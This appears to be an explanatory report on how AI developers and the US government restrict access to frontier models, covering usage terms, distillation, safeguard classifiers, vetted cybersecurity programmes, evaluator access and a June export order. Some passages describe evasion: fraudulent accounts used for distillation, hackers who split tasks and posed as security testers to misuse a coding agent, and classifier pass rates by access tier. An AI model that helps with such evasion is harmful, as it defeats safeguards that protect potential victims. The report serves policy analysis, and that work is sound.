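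Companies could also buy access through a foreign subsidiary. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) banned this on paper by extending Anthropic's restrictions from location to ownership. Anthropic now refuses any company controlled from an unsupported region, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. Under this rule, a software firm in Singapore with a Chinese parent loses access even if all its engineers work in Singapore. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such firms to share data or help the intelligence services wherever they operate, and that the firms might train rival models on Claude's answers.

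The rule took effect immediately and was the first of its kind from a major US AI company, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A lawyer quoted by CNA expected the effect to be modest because many of the affected companies had already chosen Chinese models.

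Ownership is harder to check than location, because shareholders can conceal their stakes by holding them through other companies. Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that outsiders had got around its controls and that its own compliance measures had sometimes failed, as Zhou notes in *The China Clause* (2026). A developer's list applies only to the developer's own service. When OpenAI blocked API traffic from China in July 2024, Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to eligible business customers there through Azure.

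### Identity and payment

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require business customers to answer reasonable requests about who they are and what they use Claude for. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 requires accurate account details and forbids customers from trading API keys or sharing a login. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked organisations for a government identity document before they can use some of its advanced models through the API. Google requires users to have a Google account and, for the Gemini API, to be at least 18.

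These checks are a small nuisance for an established company, but they can shut out a student whose identity card the checking service does not accept or whose bank card does not work abroad. They also reveal little about a person's intentions, and anyone with money can pay someone else to pass them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic warned in its prospectus that users it had cut off could return through replacement accounts.

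### Usage policies

A customer who opens an account accepts the developer's usage policy. As of 2025, the three companies' policies overlapped heavily, and all banned help with weapons, fraud, malicious hacking and the sexual abuse of children. They differed more on ordinary but risky work. Suppose a start-up wants to sell a chatbot that advises tenants on their legal rights. Anthropic's policy required a qualified professional to review the advice before it reached the public, and required the start-up to disclose that it used AI. OpenAI's policy banned tailored legal advice unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. Google's policy had no equivalent rule for advice, but it required human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm someone's rights in fields such as law.

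To follow the rule, a start-up has to hire a lawyer to read the model's answers, which may cost more than the model does. A start-up that skips this step may never be caught, because the developer can see the questions and answers but not whether a lawyer read them.

### Competing models and distillation

All three companies forbid customers from using their services to build competing models. OpenAI's ban applies to models trained on its output. An older set of OpenAI business terms made an exception for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models. It made another for training models that sort or classify data, as long as customers kept those models in-house. Under those terms, a shop could use ChatGPT's answers to train a program that sorts its customers' complaints, but could not sell the program to other shops.

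Anthropic's clause is broader, covering "a competing product or service" whether or not the customer trains anything. The same terms invite customers to build products on Claude, and Anthropic keeps entering new markets. In November 2026 it gave Claude a personal finance feature that connects to users' bank accounts (MacRumors, *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*, 2026, related stories). A start-up that had already built a budgeting assistant on Claude arguably became a competitor then, though Anthropic has given no sign that it would treat such a start-up as one.

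The clauses are mainly a defence against distillation. A company sends a strong model, the "teacher", a large number of questions and stores the answers. It then trains its own model, the "student", to reproduce them. For each word of an answer, the student assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and the training software measures its error:

loss = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's next word)

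The loss is 1.6 if the student gave the teacher's word a 20% chance, and 0.1 if it gave 90%. The software adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, and over millions of answers the student learns general methods as well as particular facts. It learns more when the answers show the teacher's reasoning, and it won't learn to refuse dangerous requests unless the examples include refusals. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so the dispute is about distilling a model without its owner's permission.

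OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately for its R1 model, but acknowledged that the web pages it trained on contained answers from OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic's allegations are detailed, but it traced the accounts through internet addresses and other records that outsiders cannot check.

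Anthropic has since made distillation harder. It reports that the techniques in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%, according to Help Net Security. One of its defences stops API users from editing Claude's earlier context to draw out its reasoning. A 90% cut would still have left 1.6 million of those 16 million exchanges, about ten times the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

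Critics say competitor clauses protect companies that are already ahead. The leading developers trained on other people's writing, often without permission, and now forbid others to train on their models' answers. Answers from a strong model are also among the cheapest training material, so a newcomer that obeys the clause has to pay people to write examples instead. If newcomers could train on these answers freely, users would probably get cheaper models sooner.

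Developers reply that a rival who copies their results avoids most of the cost of research, and that the copy may lack the original's safeguards. That argument is fair against someone with thousands of false accounts, but much weaker against a small company that wants to train a specialised model on a few thousand answers it has paid for. The clauses apply equally to both, and the small company is more likely to obey. Courts may not enforce these bans, so they could mainly restrain customers who have something to lose, while the best open-weight model trails the frontier by only about three months.

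In August 2025 Anthropic used its clause against its largest American rival, cutting off OpenAI's access to Claude. It said OpenAI's engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tool in breach of the terms. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was normal practice, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests and benchmarks.

During training, Anthropic also held back Fable 5.2's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language models. This limit appears in no contract. Help Net Security reports that Fable performs about as well as the cheaper Opus 5.5 in these areas. Anthropic says it is concerned about the pace of AI research, but the limit also makes Fable less useful to competitors that pay for it.

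### Rate limits

Developers cap how many requests an account can make in a minute, a day or a week. The caps share out scarce computing power and slow down anyone trying to extract large amounts of data. For example, subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable, while Pro subscribers have to buy credits for it, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?*. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid users from getting around its limits.

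A usage cap disrupts honest users most in the middle of a long task, while a distiller can get around it by opening more accounts. If Anthropic's figures are right, the 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A cap low enough to stop the distillers would have been too restrictive for ordinary customers.

### Safeguard classifiers and rerouting

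A customer in good standing can still get an answer from a different model than the one they chose. Fable's substitute is Opus 5 for biology and the older Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. They differ because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous than Fable in biology but still too capable at hacking. Opus 5 itself passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

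The cybersecurity check on Opus 5 has two steps. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, examines every request. When it flags one, a second model reads the request and the answer and decides whether to block. The check covers everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a programmer who opens an old project containing attack code could set it off without asking about hacking. When Fable reroutes a request, the user sees a message that a less powerful model is answering, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an earlier article from DeepLearning.AI.

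OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement in February 2026, when it began sending some suspicious cybersecurity requests from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. Google's Gemini API gives business customers more control. As of 2025, they could loosen or tighten the filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, but could not turn off the protections for children.

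Classifiers block many harmless requests even when they are accurate, because harmful requests are so rare. Suppose that 100 in every million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. (These numbers are invented.) It stops 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones:

99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

So 99 out of 100 blocked requests come from someone who meant no harm. If engineers reduce the share of harmless requests that get flagged from 1% to 0.45%, the classifier blocks about 4,500 harmless requests and still stops 99 harmful ones. Total blocks fall by about 55% with no loss of safety. Anthropic reported the same drop in blocks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

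But if the new classifier caught only 90 of the harmful requests, the total number of blocks would be about 4,590 instead of 4,599, which is almost the same. A fall in blocks is good evidence that honest users are blocked less often, but it shows almost nothing about whether the safeguards are as robust as before. Only tests with deliberately harmful requests can show that.

Anthropic chose to start with a broad classifier when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. MacRumors reports that the company expected the safeguards to interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they blocked nearly everything about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the broad classifier as the alternative to holding the model back for weeks or months. The company then rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained it. By August,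 biology requests fell back to a weaker model about 85% less often, and Fable could answer most questions about symptoms or laboratory results.

With Fable 5.2, biology blocks fell by a further 40% or so, and cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60%. If Fable 5.1 kept August's improvement and Anthropic measured both changes the same way, biology blocks are now at about 9% of their June level (60% of 15%).

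That still leaves out professional biologists. Anthropic deliberately blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, because the same knowledge can help someone develop a drug or make a weapon. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A chemist who asked Fable for help with similar work today would probably get a response from Opus 5 instead, and Anthropic would consider that the correct result. The chemist would have to apply for vetted access to a version with fewer safeguards.

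### Monitoring and stored data

Classifiers are weakest against people who divide a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces. In September 2025, Anthropic found that hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. Anthropic said the group had Chinese state support, though Zhou stresses that this attribution is the company's own. The hackers had given Claude small tasks and pretended to work for a security firm. To catch this kind of misuse, a developer has to store many requests and examine them together.

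Anthropic's 30-day storage of Fable traffic serves this purpose. At launch it was mandatory for all customers, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. As of 2025, OpenAI kept API logs for up to 30 days by default, and Google kept Gemini API traffic for 55 days. Law firms and hospitals may be unable to accept such storage because they have promised their clients that nobody else will hold their documents. Forrester also warns that data a company stores for safety could become visible to a government.

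With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a compromise in which software scans prompts and answers that stay on the customer's own systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the company believes this can protect customers as well as a promise to store nothing would, while still policing misuse. By the release of Fable 5.2, the software was in private testing with companies including Stripe and Salesforce. Help Net Security reports that eligible customers could continue without any storage until they adopted it. Smaller customers mostly have to accept 30 days of storage.

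Anthropic's prospectus gives a rare estimate of how much rule-breaking gets past these controls. Customers that the company identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) puts total revenue for that period at $33.242 billion, so these customers paid roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

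The estimate covers what customers paid before Anthropic restricted or closed their accounts, and it leaves out anyone the company had not caught. It also doesn't separate dangerous uses from breaches such as unauthorised resale. According to a Barron's article that Mint republished, the figure probably includes payments from AI laboratories training on Claude's answers. That would fit with Anthropic's complaints about distillation, but the filing doesn't name any customers.

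Anthropic expanded its detection in August and September and expects the share to shrink. It also told investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. A company that charges for every request earns money from rule-breakers until it finds them, so it has some reason to look less hard than it could. Anthropic's reputation, its fear of distillation and the risk of government action give it reasons to look harder.

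### Losing an account

When a developer acts against a customer, the contract gives the customer few ways to contest the decision. The table compares Anthropic's terms in November 2026, OpenAI's agreement of May 2025 and Google's Gemini API terms in 2025. Businesses that buy Gemini through Google Cloud have a different contract.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer leave without a breach? | Yes, with 30 days' notice | Only at renewal, with narrow exceptions | Yes, at any time |
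| Usual limit on what a customer can recover | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 6 months' fees |
| Who settles disputes | A private arbitrator | A private arbitrator | Courts in California |

Suspending a customer can be faster than ending the contract. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the rules, or if serving the customer would become materially more expensive. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but accepts no liability for the consequences. OpenAI may suspend a customer for a breach, a legal requirement or a security emergency. It can do so without warning where necessary, but promises to help restore access promptly once the customer has fixed the problem.

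In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, a start-up that made a coding tool, less than five days' notice before cutting off nearly all of the Claude capacity it sold the company directly. Windsurf wanted to keep paying for it, but news reports had said the start-up might be sold to OpenAI. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said that Anthropic was short of computing power and preferred customers it expected to keep, and that it would be strange to sell Claude to OpenAI.

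Windsurf could carry on without winning a legal case. It bought some Claude capacity from other providers, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts, and offered Google's Gemini at a discount. The OpenAI deal collapsed in July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and then another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained of the company. Anthropic restored direct access.

Windsurf's contract is not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether five days' notice was a breach. Under Anthropic's current standard terms, a company in its position would have to spend up to 45 days trying to settle the dispute informally before starting arbitration, and it could not recover lost profits. The terms would let it ask a court for an urgent order to restore access, but it would have to persuade a judge within days. A second supplier is better protection than these remedies. Windsurf had several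 other suppliers, but a small firm that has built its whole product around one model may have none.

### Withdrawal of a model

A developer can also withdraw a model from everyone, and customers have no right to keep it. Anthropic's policy as of 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. If OpenAI notifies a customer of a change that materially reduces the service, its agreement gives the customer five business days to give notice that it is leaving. Either way, the customer has to retest its product on a replacement, which may answer the same prompts differently.

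Notice periods apply only when the developer chooses the date. Anthropic has warned investors that export restrictions like those of June 2026 could return, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic's current terms let it suspend a service immediately when the law prohibits providing it, and a customer whose product stopped working as a result would have no claim for lost sales.

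## Access reserved for vetted organisations

A safeguard classifier evaluates the text of a request, which often doesn't reveal whether the user means harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer repairing a product or from someone planning to attack it. Blocking such requests hampers the people who secure software, but allowing them helps attackers. Vetted access lets a model developer block less once it has checked who is asking.

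OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack on the flaw. For users with vetted access, it wrote one, which a company could use to check its repairs, but refused to try it on a live website. A third version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, prepared an attack on the live site and used it to break into a test server. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

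### From Mythos Preview to three tiers

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Two months later Anthropic took a stricter approach and kept a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. It judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. For example, the model had found a flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

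According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company offered the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Under a separate programme, vetted security teams could use Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks.

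On 2 June, Anthropic added 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations* reports that Anthropic chose organisations for which an attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that, for most of them, a major breach could affect over 100 million people. The new members included power, water and healthcare companies. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

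Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* stated that the company knew of no developer with safeguards good enough to release such a model to everyone. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* reports that a week later Anthropic released such a model to the public as Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went at first to Glasswing members. Fable's deliberately broad classifiers may have allowed Anthropic to release it so soon. Days later, the US export order interrupted access to both versions.

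In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5 inside security products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users prompt a model directly. A product that scans a customer's code and returns only a list of flaws and suggested repairs is much less useful to an attacker.

On 6 October, Anthropic merged its two schemes into an expanded Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include its most capable models. The table shows the rules for each tier, taken from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

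| Tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing attack code | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised simulated attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

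### What an applicant has to show

An open-source maintainer who applies alone needs a paid Claude account and a government identity document, and may have to take a live selfie. They also describe their security work and how they will use Claude. They can get only Defense Access.

A small firm that tests other companies' defences must meet extra requirements to get Red Team Access. If it has no industry accreditation or similar credential, it must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates. It must also supply a recent contract, test report or client reference. The firm must attest that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and outgoing network traffic, uses logins that resist phishing, and replaces its access keys at least every seven days.

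Even then, the approval doesn't cover work for clients, which is most of what such a firm does. The firm needs a second approval for each client service, and its clients may receive only finished work that its staff have reviewed. Clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

Participants must let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for misuse, unless they already have an exemption. Some activities remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Serving customers without approval is one ground for removal. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

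Anthropic tested how much each access tier's classifiers would hinder an attacker. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges that required a multi-stage cyberattack. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the classifiers stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt when the user had no special access. Under Defense Access, they interrupted 46 attempts, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they interrupted none, and the model completed 34.

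ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that last result as a success rate of 68%, practically the same as the model's 67.6% with no safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some actions in the Red Team tier, such as deploying ransomware. But for most attacks, its protection depends on admitting the right people and noticing misuse afterwards. A criminal who stole a login from an approved firm would have an almost unrestricted model, so the rules about keys and devices matter as much as the identity checks.

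### OpenAI, Google and the life sciences

OpenAI's programme is now part of Daybreak, its set of cybersecurity products. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* presents it as a more open but still gated alternative to Mythos. It has two levels of vetted access. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work and accepts adults applying on their own. Daybreak Red is for simulated attacks and advanced research, and is open only to organisations and a few individuals granted exceptional access.

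Anthropic's programme now gives independent researchers broader access than OpenAI's in one respect, because Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model for this work, though some attack-related tasks remain blocked. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some earlier models, but OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards unless the user's organisation has Red. OpenAI currently requires a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, its most specialised model.

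OpenAI also keeps the reduced refusals off until an approved user turns them on, which makes accidental use less likely. It doesn't let customers build Daybreak access into products for other people, and directs companies that want to do so to a separate partner programme. Buying more from OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval.

Developers use vetted access in biology for the same reason as in cybersecurity. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes a Life Sciences Verification Program that Anthropic announced with Mythos 5.1. The current version, Mythos 5.2, is available for both fields, but approval in one doesn't carry over to the other. Anthropic's biology safeguards still apply in every tier of the cybersecurity programme, so cybersecurity approval wouldn't help a chemist studying snake venom. OpenAI also restricts its life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind.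 Google limited its first release of Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users.

### What vetted users have found

Glasswing participants reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July 2026. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of these flaws, about a quarter, had a critical or high severity rating by October.

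The partners' figure comes from a survey that produced only 33 reports. ETV Bharat adds that organisations classified their findings differently and that fewer than half said how many flaws they had repaired, often because the work was unfinished. The survey therefore shows that participants found many flaws, but not how much safer their systems became.

Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large as the survey results, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. About 200 organisations had access by June, so a fivefold increase would roughly follow if those missing from the survey did nearly as well as those in it. That assumption may be too optimistic, since organisations with impressive results had more reason to report them.

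Mozilla's results are more convincing because it found and fixed the flaws. It fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* also reports 2,000 bugs at the internet company Cloudflare, 400 of them serious.

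Progress on open-source software looks much slower. Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws on 2 November. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws marked only 217 as fixed.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, calls this "a staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives too harsh a measure, because most of those possible flaws had not yet reached anyone who could fix them. Without duplicates and withdrawn reports, the ledger contains 5,276 entries, of which about 4% are marked as fixed. Even that is probably too low, because Garrity traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws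 to Anthropic, and developers usually publish a flaw when they have a repair for it. But the ledger gained 4,613 entries and only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November, which is hard to explain by slow record-keeping alone.

The maintainers who have to make these repairs are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic in the first weeks to send reports more slowly. In October, Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, which scans open-source projects for free but leaves maintainers to check the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, rejected 19 of 34 reports and confirmed six as low-severity flaws. VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting assessment. Results from a single project cannot show how accurate the scanner is in general,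 but the 94% figure evidently doesn't apply to every batch of unchecked reports.

Garrity also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws. He takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but a successful head start for defenders would also leave few flaws for attackers to use. The low number doesn't show that Glasswing worked either, because attackers use only a small share of known flaws anyway. Anthropic is now more modest than it was in April, writing that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026).

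### The head start and who receives it

Anthropic argues that restricting Mythos gives the people who maintain important software a chance to repair it before other developers have equally capable models. In June it expected rivals to catch up within six to 12 months. That fits Epoch AI's October estimate of how far the open-weight model GLM-5.3 lagged in cybersecurity, so the first Glasswing partners had roughly half a year in which few outsiders could match their tools.

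The head start was long enough for Mozilla to repair hundreds of flaws, but too short for many volunteers. It may leave slow organisations worse off, because attackers can use each published repair to find the weakness in the old version, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox demonstrated. If a Glasswing partner found a flaw in April, a hospital still running the old software in October gains little from the discovery.

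The early access was also commercially valuable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage alongside talent and data. Two large security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were launch partners, and a smaller competitor had to sell against them without the same model. Companies also advertised their admission, as the security company ArmorCode did when it was accepted into the original verification programme (Lagonsin, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*, 2026).

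Amazon and Google, both large shareholders in Anthropic, were also launch partners. Including them made sense because a flaw in their software could affect an enormous number of people. But choosing partners by how many people depend on their software will usually favour the largest companies, even if nobody intends it.

The October programme opened vetted access to many who had been left out. Small firms, open-source maintainers and independent researchers can now apply, and Anthropic aims to answer most of them within days. Existing Glasswing members keep some advantages. They move into the Specialized tier without a new review for the models they already use, while new applicants to that tier must prove they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what work they can't do in the Red Team tier. Independent researchers cannot apply for either of the two higher tiers, even if they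 find flaws professionally.

Organisations outside the United States have a further disadvantage because Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. A European power company that wants this tier therefore needs the approval of a foreign state as well as a foreign company. Indian industry complained about being left out before some Indian firms gained access. The June expansion covered more than 15 countries, so Anthropic did not reserve Mythos for Americans, but most of the world is still left out.

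Products that run Mythos in the background could help organisations that would never pass the vetting or that lack security staff to use the model directly. A small business can buy a scanning service and receive fixes without its own Mythos account. This spreads the benefit widely but makes the approved security vendors more important, since their customers depend on them for the model's results.

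Urgency was a reasonable excuse for Anthropic to choose the first partners itself in April, because an open application process would have used up part of the head start, but it is a weaker excuse for a permanent programme. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Under the October rules, Anthropic still decides whom to admit, and the US government is involved only in the highest tier.

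### Access for outside researchers and evaluators

A security team needs a model that refuses less, but a safety evaluator may need access to the model's internals. If a model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, the refusal doesn't show whether it lacks the knowledge or has it and might reveal it to someone who bypasses the safeguards. An evaluator could find out by testing a version without safeguards, or by training the model to stop refusing.

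Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examine how developers could allow this safely. Their report comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, which consulted 39 experts. It uses three levels of access:

- With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests and reads the answers, much as a customer does, and receives only basic documentation.
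- With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see some internal data, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and may be able to fine-tune the model.
- With white-box access, the evaluator can examine the weights, the model's internal activity, its training data and the developer's own test results.

Black-box tests can reveal dangerous answers, but evaluators can try only a limited number of prompts and may misjudge why the model answered as it did. Deeper access makes the tests more reliable, but it also makes a leak more damaging. The taskforce rates the risk of model theft as medium when an evaluator can only send requests, because someone could use the answers for distillation, and as high when the evaluator can read the model's internals. It considers permission to change those internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, because someone could remove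 safeguards or insert a hidden weakness.

Evaluators' access varies between companies. UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The Indian Express reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks. Independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research also test models for developers. But Hurel and colleagues cite research that found that some companies gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access", including to internal components and versions without safeguards where appropriate, but the code doesn't define how much access is sufficient.

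The taskforce proposes that developers, evaluators and governments agree on common names for levels of access, turn them into shared security standards, and revise the standards as threats change. An evaluator might use a login that expires automatically to examine the weights inside a sealed computing environment from which nobody can export files. The evaluator's contract could require it to delete its data afterwards and report dangerous abilities to the developer within a set number of hours. The contract could also protect researchers from liability for work done in good faith.

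These measures would answer many of the security objections to outside testing, but they would do less to stop a developer from refusing access because it expects an embarrassing result. Google supported the project, and staff from frontier developers took part in the workshops, so the emphasis on protecting models is unsurprising. The risk ratings are expert judgements, which the report calls indicative. The report also deliberately leaves "sufficient access" undefined, so an evaluator that wants to see the weights would still have to persuade the company that owns them.

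## Governments deciding who may use a model

Until 2026, the US government mostly let American developers decide who could use their models. That began to change after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that by early May the White House had opposed a plan to give more organisations access to it. According to the consultancy EY, the administration also announced voluntary agreements on 5 May for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to test several developers' models before release.

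### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after calling off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The final version lets the government preview new models for up to 30 days, down from 90 in a draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, quotes a former White House lawyer who calls this a minor win for the technology industry. He adds that companies still fear the voluntary system will become mandatory.

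The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of how capable models are at cyber operations and a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

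The 30 days come before the partners get access, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners may have a model before everyone else does. An ordinary customer could therefore wait much longer than a month.

The order also prohibits using this part to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But that limit does not affect agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

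### The export order of 12 June

The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after the company released Fable 5 to the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June and covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A speaker in the House of Lords, whose remarks appear in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to act. Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

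Access partly returned on 26 June. The University of Surrey says the controls ended on 1 July, so most users were without Fable for nearly three weeks.

The Commerce Department did not publicly explain its legal basis. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked the department to confirm their understanding of it. They believed the department had sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. It takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a general rule.

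### How export law can reach a hosted model

When a foreigner uses a hosted model, its weights can stay in the country, so it is not obvious what the developer exports. But under US law, a company can export technology without sending it abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

The June order went further by treating the use of a model as an export. Suppose a firm in Boston has a sales tool that sends requests to Fable through an API, and one of its salespeople is French. The firm could need a licence before she uses the tool, even though she is in Massachusetts and never sees the weights. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns companies to look for such hidden connections, including automated agents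 that pass requests to a controlled model. Checking where a request comes from does not solve the problem, because an internet address may show which country a person is in but not their citizenship.

Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department had earlier advised cloud companies that letting a customer use a remote computer is not in itself an export if the customer receives no software or technology, and the order is hard to reconcile with that advice.

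The four lawmakers raised other legal doubts. They thought the department had used a rule meant to keep technology away from foreign military intelligence, and they asked what evidence there was of that risk. They also asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as the Act requires before it controls an emerging technology. A court might never have answered these questions, because the Act exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary law that companies use to challenge federal agencies, and because Anthropic complied on the day it received the order.

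### The evidence behind the June order

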